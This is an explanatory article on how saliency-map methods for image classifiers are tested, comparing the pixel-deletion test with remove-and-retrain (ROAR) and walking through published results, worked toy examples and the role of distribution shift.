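# Why saliency maps can pass a pixel-removal test and fail it once the model is retrained

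## What is a saliency map, and how is it tested by removing pixels?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfinch" or "fire engine". A saliency map (also called an attribution map or heatmap) is a common way to explain a single prediction. It gives each pixel a score that should be high if the pixel mattered a lot to the prediction. Engineers can use these maps to look for undesirable behaviour, such as a classifier recognising a bird by the feeder it sits on. Dozens of methods for computing the maps exist, and two methods often give different maps for the same prediction, so researchers need to test which maps are good. A common test is to remove the pixels with the highest scores and measure how much worse the classifier performs.

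The last layer of the network produces one number per class, the class score $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ and image $x$. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the class scores before the softmax. After the softmax, a class's probability can rise even if its own score stays the same, because the scores of the other classes fall.

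### Three base estimators

A base estimator is a method that computes a single map per prediction. The simplest one is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$. In such a model the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but in the neighbourhood of one given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives

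$$e_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A large value means that a small change to pixel $i$ would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives.

In a colour image each pixel has three values, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude among their three derivatives, which discards the sign. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018; published at NeurIPS 2019) defines the map as the derivative itself, sign included. The choice affects how pixels are ranked, since a pixel with a derivative of −5 may come first by magnitude and last by value.

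Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. It comes from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, who wanted to visualise what a network built only from convolutional layers had learned. Most units in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. When the ordinary gradient travels backwards through a ReLU, it passes if the unit was active for this image and stops if it was not. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition, that the backward signal itself must be positive:

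$$R_n = R_{n+1}\cdot \mathbf{1}(X_n > 0)\cdot \mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0)$$

Here $X_n$ is the input to the ReLU in the forward pass, $R_{n+1}$ is the signal that arrives in the backward pass, and each $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise. If a signal of −3 reaches an active unit, the gradient method passes −3 to the layer below, whereas guided backpropagation passes zero. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out only if there is a path from it to the output on which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. The map therefore contains many more zeros than the gradient, and in general it is no longer the derivative of the class score.

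The third base estimator, integrated gradients, deals with a weakness of the plain gradient, which goes wrong where the score has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give an example with one feature, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Between $x=0$ and $x=1$ the output climbs by about 0.993, so the feature accounts for nearly everything. At $x=1$ the curve is almost flat, however, and the derivative is only 0.034. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a reference image $x^0$ that should contain no information, moving towards the real image in $k$ small steps, and averaging the gradient along the way:

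$$e_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\partial S_c\left(x^0 + \frac{j}{k}(x - x^0)\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

For integrated gradients, Hooker and colleagues used a black reference image and 25 steps, so the gradient is computed at 25 points as the photograph fades in from black. With enough steps, the scores of all pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x^0)$, a property called completeness. In the one-feature example, integrated gradients returns the full 0.993.

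The scores depend on the reference. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x_i^0$, a black pixel gets a score of zero under a black reference, even if the classifier relies heavily on that pixel being dark. Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence with the model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature gets a score of 1/2. With (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are valid because they compare the same point with different references.

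### Averaging over noisy copies

Maps from base estimators tend to look speckled. An ensemble estimator is meant to improve on them. It makes several copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a base map for each noisy copy, and combines the maps. Let $g_j$ be the score of one pixel in the map of copy $j$, and $J$ the number of copies (Hooker and colleagues used 15). Three ways of combining the maps matter here.

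$$\text{SmoothGrad} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j g_j$$

$$\text{SmoothGrad-Squared} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j g_j^2$$

$$\text{VarGrad} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (g_j - \bar g)^2$$

In the last formula, $\bar g$ is the mean of the $g_j$, so VarGrad is the variance of the noisy scores. SmoothGrad-Squared has no paper of its own. According to Hooker and colleagues, it was the default setting in the open-source code for SmoothGrad.

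These similar formulas can rank pixels in opposite orders. For example, suppose one pixel scores +4 and −4 in two noisy copies of an image, and a second pixel scores +2 and +2. SmoothGrad gives 0 and 2, so it ranks the second pixel higher. SmoothGrad-Squared gives 16 and 4, and VarGrad gives 16 and 0, so both rank the first pixel higher. SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad, so the two are nearly equal wherever the noisy scores average about zero. Another version of SmoothGrad, the first one Sarpong and Commey write down, averages absolute values and would give 4 and 2 here. Hooker and colleagues define SmoothGrad with the signs kept.

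All three recipes work on top of any base estimator, which makes nine combinations.

### Why there is no answer key

We can't check a saliency map against the true importance of each pixel, because nobody knows those values. Hooker and colleagues point out in their introduction that if we knew what was important to the model, we would not need to estimate it.

Human judgement is a poor way to test a saliency map. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) discuss the example of a handwritten "3" in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. A map that highlights the whole digit looks sensible, but it does not explain why the classifier chose "3" and not "8". Part of the evidence is the absence of strokes on the left, which a map that highlights only the digit leaves out. A classifier may also rely on the background, and then a correct map will look wrong to anyone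 who expects it to outline the object.

Researchers want saliency maps to be faithful. A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model actually uses. A driver might say she took the ring road to avoid traffic when she was following the satnav without thinking. Her explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and a listener couldn't tell that it was unfaithful from the explanation alone.

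### The deletion test

If a saliency map correctly identifies the pixels that matter, destroying those pixels should worsen the prediction. Samek and colleagues built a general procedure on this idea, extending earlier work that flipped single pixels in black-and-white images. They ranked the regions of each image by their score in the map, then overwrote them one at a time with random colours, starting with the most relevant. After each step, they ran the damaged image through the unchanged classifier. Each region was nine by nine pixels, and they overwrote 100 regions per image, or 15.7 percent of its area. They used 5,040 images from each of three data sets and repeated everything ten times to even out the randomness of the colours.

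To sum up a whole curve in one number they used the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output for the predicted class, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. If a map ranks the decisive regions first, the output falls early and the AOPC is large.

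In a later version of the test, Hooker and colleagues remove single pixels instead of squares, take out a fraction $t$ of the image at once, and report accuracy over a test set instead of the output for one class. The pattern of removed and kept positions in an image is called its mask. A network needs a number at every position, so the experimenter must choose a value to replace the removed pixels. Samek and colleagues chose random colours because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. Hooker and colleagues chose the mean colour.

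### Remove-and-retrain

A photograph with grey specks scattered over it looks unlike anything in the training set. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Hooker and colleagues worry that accuracy in the deletion test may fall either because informative pixels have been removed or because the altered images are unlike the training images.

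Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, alters the training images in the same way as the test images and trains a new network on them, so that the network has already seen grey specks when it is tested. The two procedures compare as follows.

| Step | Deletion test | Remove-and-retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Use the trained classifier to compute a map for every test image | Use the trained classifier to compute a map for every training image and every test image |
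| Rank | Sort the pixels of each image by score | Sort the pixels of each image by score |
| Remove | Put the replacement value in the top fraction *t* of each test image | Put the replacement value in the top fraction *t* of each training and test image |
| Train | Nothing | Train a new network of the same design, from random initial weights, on the altered training images |
| Score | Measure the original classifier on the altered test images | Measure the new network on the altered test images |
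| Good result for the map | Low accuracy | Low accuracy |

Training the same design twice gives slightly different networks, so Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each altered data set and averaged their accuracies. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and three collections of photographs, ImageNet (objects of all kinds), Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels. Across all the estimators they compared, they needed 540 altered data sets, including those for the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, which keeps only the top-scored pixels. Training five networks on each data set took 2,700 training runs, while the deletion test requires no training.

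Another difference is that the deletion test scores one particular model, while ROAR scores a series of new ones. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on another attribution technique, therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the *data set*. Researchers have used ROAR anyway, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), a critique, lists about a dozen papers that adopted it as a benchmark for attribution methods.

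Redundancy means that the same information about the label is available from more than one set of features. A traffic light shows "stop" by both its colour and the position of the lit lamp, so a driver who cannot see colours can still tell when to stop. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. In ROAR, accuracy may stay high until every copy of some piece of information is gone, which is partly why Hooker and colleagues measured it at several values of $t$.

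### Two controls that ignore the model

Removing enough pixels of any kind will eventually lower accuracy, so both tests need a baseline to compare the drop with.

The random baseline removes the same share of pixels but selects them at random. Samek and colleagues compared their maps with a random order, and Hooker and colleagues later did the same for ROAR. By this test, a method that cannot beat the baseline is no better than guessing at finding important pixels.

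Hooker and colleagues added a second control, the Sobel edge filter, an image-processing method from 1968. It slides a small fixed grid of whole numbers over the image and gives a high score wherever brightness changes sharply, mostly along the outlines of objects. Its ranking of pixels depends on the image, unlike the random baseline's, but it still makes no use of the classifier, so the ranking would be the same for a perfect network and an untrained one. Every saliency method under test has access to the trained weights, so one would expect it to outperform both controls.

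### One small image through both tests

Take a grey image of three by three pixels, with letters from a (top left) to i (bottom right), that shows a bright vertical bar. The classifier has two classes, "vertical" and "horizontal", and all the numbers are invented. Its two scores are

$$S_V = 2b + 1.5h - d - 0.5f, \qquad S_H = 2d + 1.5f - b - 0.5h$$

The model is linear, so the gradient of $S_V$ is its list of weights. The example removes the third of the pixels with the largest gradient magnitudes by setting them to a middle grey of 0.5.

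| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gradient of the "vertical" score | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Brightness after removal | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The deletion test removes b first, then h, then d, which lowers the "vertical" score from 3.0 to 2.2, 1.6 and 1.2. The drops from the starting value are 0, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8, and their average, the AOPC, is 1.0. The softmax probability of "vertical" falls from 0.98 to 0.69. If we instead remove three pixels at random, say a, then f, then i, the score ends at 2.8 because only f carries any weight, and the probability is still 0.96. The AOPC is then 0.1, so the map easily beats the random baseline.

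Remove-and-retrain needs many images. Suppose there are a thousand noisy training images of bars and two hundred test images. Each image gets its own map from the old classifier and loses the three pixels that map ranks highest. A vertical bar loses b, h and d, while a horizontal bar, ranked by the gradient of $S_H$, loses d, f and b. A new classifier starts from random weights, trains on the thousand altered images, and sorts the two hundred altered test images into vertical and horizontal. If such a classifier gets 85 percent right after random removal, then 70 percent after removal by the map is a good result for the map, and 95 percent is worse than random removal, whatever the map's AOPC was.

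## What happened to the scores when the models were retrained?

After training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 classifies 76.68 percent of the test images correctly. If we replace a random 90 percent of the pixels in every test image with the mean colour, the same network gets about 0.5 percent right, which is close to guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way gets 63.53 percent of the altered test images right. So the remaining tenth of the pixels holds enough information to classify most of the photographs, but the original network could not use it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) first reported this experiment in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, a workshop paper on ImageNet alone, and extended it to two more data sets for the 2019 NeurIPS version.

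The workshop version also reports that a network retrained with 99 percent of the pixels removed at random still reached 45.40 percent accuracy, and suggests redundancy as the reason.

After retraining, a map used to remove 90 percent of the pixels beats the random baseline if it lowers accuracy below 63.53 percent, so a good map can win by a wide margin. Without retraining, random removal already lowers accuracy to 0.5 percent. Even a perfect map could then win by only half a point, so any real difference between maps has to appear when fewer pixels are removed.

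### The size of the experiment

Hooker and colleagues used the same network design on all three data sets, which differ a lot in size.

| Data set | Training images | Test images | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 76.68 |
| Food 101 | 75,750 | 25,250 | 84.54 |
| Birdsnap | 47,386 | 2,443 | 66.65 |

The accuracies in the last column are averages over ten training runs. According to the workshop version, most earlier tests of this kind had altered fewer than 6,000 images.

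They evaluated 18 estimators, including the three base estimators, ensembles built on each of them, and versions that square a single map. For each estimator, they altered the images at five fractions of pixels, either removing the top pixels or keeping only those. This made 180 altered copies of each data set, or 540 across the three data sets.

Two details of the set-up affect how to read the scores. In the workshop version, each map explains the class that the network predicted, even when that prediction was wrong. Clean accuracy was about 76 percent, so nearly a quarter of the ImageNet test maps explain a mistake. Hooker and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and the number of training steps once per data set, then kept them fixed for every altered copy. This makes the comparison between estimators fair, but a network tuned on the altered images might score higher. A retrained accuracy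 is therefore best read as a lower limit on how much information about the label is left.

### The same maps in both tests

Hooker and colleagues plot the results with and without retraining side by side. Without retraining, the original network's accuracy falls steeply as more of the top-scored pixels are removed, whether the scores come from the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Anyone who saw only these results would conclude that all three maps find pixels that matter.

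The curves are much flatter with retraining. When the gradient map is used to select the pixels on ImageNet, the retrained network classifies 72.94 percent of images correctly after 10 percent removal and 70.72 percent after 70 percent removal. Accuracy then drops another four points at 90 percent removal. The maps and the altered test images are the same in both halves of the figure, so the retraining alone accounts for the difference.

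The retrained curves also lie above the curve for random removal nearly everywhere, which means the maps usually did worse than random removal. The table below gives the averages at 90 percent removal on ImageNet. Its three ensembles use the gradient as their base estimator.

| Method that selects the pixels | Accuracy after retraining (%) | Loss compared with unaltered images (points) |
|---|---|---|
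| Random baseline | 63.53 | 13.15 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 10.74 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 9.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 8.48 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 6.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 70.10 | 6.58 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 65.59 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 66.27 |

After retraining, removing pixels at random lowers accuracy about twice as much as removing those ranked highest by guided backpropagation. Removal by the Sobel filter, which does not use the network, also lowers accuracy more than removal by any of the three base estimators.

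SmoothGrad makes the gradient worse by a little over three points and takes more computation. Applied to integrated gradients, it requires 375 gradient computations per image, 25 steps for each of 15 noisy copies. Hooker and colleagues warn in their abstract that some ensembles are no better than the underlying method and require far more computation.

The last two rows, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, differ sharply from the others. Both methods start from the same noisy gradients as SmoothGrad, but networks retrained without the pixels they select classify only about one image in ten correctly. Accuracy also falls below 30 percent when the two methods start from integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. By the test's standard these maps are excellent, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* cautions that a better retrained score is not by itself evidence that a map holds more information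 about the model.

### Birds and dishes

On the other two data sets, the base estimators do worse than random removal by a wider margin, again measured by retrained accuracy after 90 percent removal.

| Method that selects the pixels | Birdsnap (%) | Food 101 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random baseline | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
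| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 |

When a network is retrained on Birdsnap photographs with 90 percent of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy drops by 28.5 points. If integrated gradients is used to select which pixels to remove, accuracy drops by only 6.4 points. The drop is smallest with SmoothGrad on gradients, where the retrained network reaches 65.02 percent accuracy, less than two points below a network trained on whole photographs.

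The ranking of the three base estimators varies by data set. The gradient is the best on ImageNet and Birdsnap, and guided backpropagation is the best on Food 101. Integrated gradients, which has the strongest theoretical support of the three because of its completeness property, ranks last on the two smaller data sets, Birdsnap and Food 101.

When guided backpropagation ranks the pixels in Birdsnap images, retrained accuracy is 58.47 percent after removing the top 10 percent of pixels, falls to 55.47 percent at 50 percent removal, and rises to 59.76 percent at 90 percent, slightly above where it was at 10 percent. Removing more pixels cannot restore the information they held about the bird, so retrained accuracy must depend on something besides how much of the image is left.

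### Are the base estimators worse than random at every fraction?

Hooker and colleagues write that the base estimators do worse than random removal at every fraction they tested. In their results table, random removal does more damage in 42 of 45 comparisons (three base estimators, five fractions and three data sets). The three exceptions are all for guided backpropagation at 10 percent removal. The next table gives its retrained accuracy minus that of the random baseline, so a negative number means that guided backpropagation did more damage than random removal.

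| Data set | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.36 | +0.89 | +2.05 | +4.42 | +6.85 |
| Birdsnap | −1.64 | +1.99 | +4.37 | +10.83 | +21.64 |
| Food 101 | −0.60 | +0.82 | +1.45 | +5.45 | +7.32 |

The claim seems to have been true in the workshop version, where the closest base estimator at 10 percent removal fell 0.01 points short of the random baseline. Training the models again for the 2019 version was enough to reverse that result.

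These wins are small. On Birdsnap, 1.64 points is about 40 of the 2,443 test images. Still, guided backpropagation wins on all three data sets at the same fraction, which seems somewhat unlikely to be chance. The pixels it scores highest may be slightly harder to replace than average, while the rest of its ranking does not pick out such pixels.

SmoothGrad on guided backpropagation is a larger exception. It beats random removal on Food 101 at 10 percent (by 2.3 points), 30 percent and 50 percent, and on Birdsnap at 10 percent (by 5.4 points) and 30 percent. The abstract lists only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared as better than random, which is a fair summary of the curves as a whole and of every point above 50 percent, but not of every point at or below it.

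At 10 percent removal, the methods barely differ, at least on ImageNet. Random removal lowers accuracy from 76.68 to 72.65 percent, and the three base estimators lower it to between 72.29 and 73.17 percent. The differences grow as more pixels are removed. For integrated gradients, the gap from the random baseline widens from half a point at 10 percent removal to 2.9 points at 50 percent and 4.7 points at 90 percent.

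### How much do repeated trainings differ?

A gap between two methods is meaningful only if it is large compared with the variation between repeated trainings. In the public NeurIPS (2019) reviews, one reviewer asked how significant the differences between the rankings were, but called this a minor problem because the most important differences are large.

The results table gives averages over five trainings without their spread, but the workshop version gives some spreads for ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 76.16 ± 0.15 percent, and accuracy after random removal of 90 percent of the pixels was 63.71 ± 0.13 percent. With spreads this small, chance variation between trainings is very unlikely to explain the 3.2-point gap between the gradient and the random baseline, and even less likely to explain the 6.9-point gap for guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation's 0.36-point advantage over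 random removal at 10 percent is much closer to the size of that variation.

The ensembles' scores vary far more. At 90 percent removal, the workshop version reports 10.78 ± 7.85 percent for SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients and 17 ± 3.45 percent for SmoothGrad-Squared on guided backpropagation. The gap to random removal is more than fifty points, so a spread of almost eight points does not undermine that comparison. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad differ by only 0.68 points in the ImageNet table, which, given that spread, should not count as a win for VarGrad.

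Hooker and colleagues trained the ImageNet networks again, with different settings, for the second version of the experiment, so we can also compare the two versions.

| Method that selects 90% of the pixels on ImageNet | Workshop version, 2018 (%) | NeurIPS version, 2019 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 63.71 | 63.53 |
| Gradient | 67.76 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.52 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.40 | 70.38 |
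| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 10.79 | 11.09 |

Gradient and integrated gradients swap places between the two columns, so I would not conclude that either is better on ImageNet. All three methods stay clearly above the random baseline in both columns.

Other researchers have since run remove-and-retrain on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, where training takes little compute. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when integrated gradients or guided backpropagation selects the pixels to remove, accuracy does not drop until 70 percent of the pixels are gone. Other methods did lower accuracy in that test, including Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, smooth maps. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly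 at finding the pixels that contribute most. It compared eight methods at five fractions with three trainings each, for a total of 120 trainings, and the paper cites the number of retrainings as the reason for leaving out ImageNet. The poor results for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation are therefore not limited to ResNet-50 or large photographs, although the CIFAR-10 results come from fewer and smaller experiments.

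### What Hooker and colleagues concluded

Hooker and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2019 paper that many popular methods produce estimates of importance that are "not better than a random designation of feature importance". Only certain ensembles, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, do better, and how the noisy maps are combined is critical. Hooker and colleagues are more cautious about the gap between the two tests, writing only that distribution shift *may* account for part of the loss in performance without retraining. They consider a replacement colour uninformative only once a network has had the chance to learn that it carries no information.

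The benchmark measures the accuracy of estimators only relative to each other and to chance. The workshop version says that guided backpropagation and integrated gradients should not be taken to represent the wider families of methods they belong to. It also lists its use of a single model and a single data set as limitations. The 2019 version used more than one data set but still used ResNet-50 throughout.

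The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the poor scores. One thought the benchmark might be at fault because it generally couldn't distinguish between the saliency methods, and asked for an investigation into why. The base estimators do end up within about four points of each other at 90 percent removal on ImageNet. Another reviewer replied that one way of analysing explanations need not separate all of them. The critical reviewer raised the paper's rating after the discussion but kept the objection. That reviewer also asked for a direct comparison with the deletion test and an experiment with a coarse method such as Grad-CAM, in case the benchmark favours maps of a certain style.

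## Why does accuracy collapse without retraining?

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, and it multiplies the mean colour by the same weights as any other colour. Only training on altered images can teach it to ignore the grey pixels. The original network was trained on ordinary photographs, so it processes the grey pixels as part of the scene.

Hooker and colleagues cite two 2017 papers that had already raised this concern, *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* by Dabkowski and Gal and *Interpretable explanations of black boxes by meaningful perturbation* by Fong and Vedaldi. Both propose saliency methods that work by altering the image, so the problem affects how some maps are made as well as how researchers test them.

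### What a grey pixel does to a trained network

The early layers of a convolutional network apply small filters that compare neighbouring pixels. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right outputs zero everywhere on a strip of bright sky with the values 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. If we replace the middle pixel with the data set's mean colour, a grey of 0.5, it becomes a dark dot in the sky. The outputs change to 0, −0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the strip now has two edges. A ReLU then passes the 0.3 and blocks the −0.3, so the two don't cancel in the next layer.

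Scattering the grey pixels makes this much worse. Each filter in the first layer of a ResNet-50 covers a window of seven by seven pixels. If 10 percent of the pixels are removed at random, the chance that a window contains no grey pixel is $0.9^{49}$, or about 0.6 percent. Nearly every output of the first layer therefore changes, even though 90 percent of the photograph is intact. If the same 10 percent formed one solid square in the middle of an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 88 percent of the windows would miss it.

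Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, ran an experiment that fits this account. They removed random squares, from 1 to 32 pixels wide, from ImageNet photographs and measured the confidence of a ResNet-18 that they did not retrain. When they replaced the removed pixels with zeros, confidence fell faster for smaller squares, even when the total area removed was the same. The squares were random, so differences in importance can't explain the result. Loss of information is also an unlikely explanation, because smaller squares seem to destroy less of it. A single missing pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours, while a large square may hide a bird's whole head.

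The replacement values may even raise a trained network's score for a particular class. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave a ResNet-50 images made entirely of replacement values. If these values carried no information, the network should have given every class nearly the same score. But for most of the replacement values they tried, it predicted some class with high confidence.

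*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a medical example. A classifier correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, but blacking out regions unrelated to the tumour changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A deletion test on this scan would give a good score to a map that ranked the irrelevant regions first.

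The errors in their experiment lean towards one class, "healthy", even when they avoid masking the central regions where a tumour is most likely to be. Sridhar and colleagues call this missingness bias. To measure it, they compare how often the model predicts each class on altered inputs $x'$ and on clean inputs $x$:

$$\text{MissingnessBias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\text{Class}(f(x'))\;\Big\|\;\mathbb{E}\,\text{Class}(f(x))\Big)$$

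$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of frequencies differs from another. If a model predicts "tumour" and "healthy" equally often on clean scans, but predicts "healthy" for 90 percent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. The bias is zero if the frequencies stay the same. It would also be zero if masking turned the model's predictions into random guesses in the original proportions, so a low value does not prove that masking is harmless.

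### How much of the drop does retraining recover?

The ImageNet results for random removal allow a simple calculation. Let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be the accuracy on unaltered images, $A_{\text{old}}$ the accuracy of the original network on altered images, and $A_{\text{new}}$ the accuracy of the retrained one. At 90 percent removal,

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{old}}}_{76.68 - 0.5 \,=\, 76.18} \;=\; \underbrace{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{new}}}_{76.68 - 63.53 \,=\, 13.15} \;+\; \underbrace{A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}}_{63.53 - 0.5 \,=\, 63.03}$$

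Without retraining, accuracy falls by 76.18 points. Retraining recovers 63.03 of those points, or about 83 percent, and leaves a loss of 13.15. Missing information accounts for at most 13.15 points of the original drop, because the retrained model may not use all the information left in the images.

For a saliency map, we can calculate only an upper limit on the accuracy that retraining recovers. When the gradient selects the pixels to remove, 9.93 points remain lost after retraining. The original network's accuracy can't fall below zero, so retraining recovers at most 66.75 points. The original network's accuracy can therefore collapse almost completely under either random or gradient-based removal, although gradient-based removal leaves more usable information in the images.

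Only part of the 63.03 points comes from distribution shift, meaning the original network's reaction to unfamiliar inputs. The rest comes from removing features that the original network used but a new network can replace. Suppose a classifier recognises fire engines by their red paint. If we remove the red pixels, it fails because it has lost the feature it relied on. A new network trained on the altered images may learn to recognise ladders instead, which restores accuracy. The recovered points would then reflect the original classifier's reliance on red paint.

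Random removal may have a similar effect. Perhaps the original ResNet-50 relies on the fine texture of fur and feathers, which is lost when only a scattered tenth of the pixels remain, while the retrained network can classify images using broad areas of colour. We can't tell from the accuracies alone how many of the 63.03 points come from each cause.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes ROAR as a way to separate importance from distribution shift. That would be right if the retrained network had to rely on the same features as the original, but nothing in the procedure requires this. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues write more cautiously in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) that the intended effect of removal and the unintended effect of the shift are hard to separate.

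The split also applies only to 90 percent removal, where the images look least like photographs. Picard and colleagues measured how far altered images lie from the training images in the network's internal representation. On average, 80 percent of the deletion score built up while the images were still fairly close to the training data. This is partly because the score adds up the class output after each removal, and that output is highest at the start. Still, the result suggests that distribution shift may not explain 83 percent of the drop at every removal fraction.

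### A data set with known informative features

Hooker and colleagues also compared the two tests on synthetic data, where they knew which features carried information about the label. Each example has 16 features, and only the first four are informative:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label $y$ depends on the sign of a hidden number $z$. The vector $a$ sets how strongly each feature reflects $z$, and only its first four entries are nonzero. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$, scaled for each feature by the vector $d$. The term $\epsilon$ adds a little more noise, which the calculations below treat as independent for each feature. Hooker and colleagues drew all of these values from a standard normal distribution. They drew $a$ and $d$ once for the whole data set and the other values anew for each example. Because of the division by ten,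 the shared noise is typically about ten times as strong as the signal.

They fitted a least-squares model, a linear model whose weights minimise the squared prediction error. Then they removed features in the correct order of importance, in random order, and in the reverse of the correct order. The reverse order is the worst possible ranking because it removes all 12 uninformative features before any informative one.

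Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even with the worst ranking, so someone who saw only that curve might think the ranking was good. With ROAR, accuracy did not fall until 75 percent of the features, or 12 of the 16, had been removed. After that point, the ranking started to remove the informative features.

It may seem odd that the original model suffers from losing features that are unrelated to the label. Its weights explain why. With plenty of data, least squares gives weights $w$ that solve $\Sigma w = c\,a$, where $c$ is a constant and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features:

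$$\Sigma = \frac{a a^\top}{100} + d d^\top + \frac{I}{100}$$

The first term of $\Sigma$ multiplied by $w$ is a multiple of $a$, so we can move it to the right-hand side, where it changes only the constant. What remains is $(d d^\top + I/100)\,w \propto a$. Trying a solution of the form $w = a - \beta d$ gives

$$w \propto a - \beta d, \qquad \beta = \frac{a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2 + 0.01}$$

An uninformative feature has $a_i = 0$, so its weight is proportional to $-\beta d_i$. This is zero only if $a \cdot d$ or $d_i$ happens to be zero, which practically never occurs with random draws. The fitted model therefore uses the "uninformative" features. It uses them to cancel the shared noise, because the total weight on $\eta$ is

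$$w \cdot d \propto \frac{0.01\,(a \cdot d)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 + 0.01} \approx 0$$

Noise-cancelling headphones work in a similar way. A microphone on the outside picks up the drone of an aircraft engine but none of the music. The headphones use its signal to subtract the drone, so the drone comes back if we unplug the microphone.

For example, let $a_i = 1$ for the four informative features, and let $d_i = 1$ for every feature except the fourth, which has $d_4 = -1$. The weights are then very close to 7/8 for the first three features, 9/8 for the fourth, and −1/8 for each of the 12 uninformative ones. With all features present, the shared noise $\eta$ cancels. Replacing each uninformative feature with its mean, zero, leaves another $\eta/8$ in the output, where the signal is only $0.375z$. The accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the output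 and $z$. This gives the following results.

| Uninformative features removed | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all features (%) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Accuracy of the original model (%) | 84.8 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 57.7 |
| Accuracy after refitting (%) | 84.8 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 83.3 |

The refitted model loses only 1.5 points because it can cancel the noise $\eta$ using the informative features alone. The fourth of these features carries the noise with the opposite sign, so adding it to one of the others removes the noise and keeps the signal.

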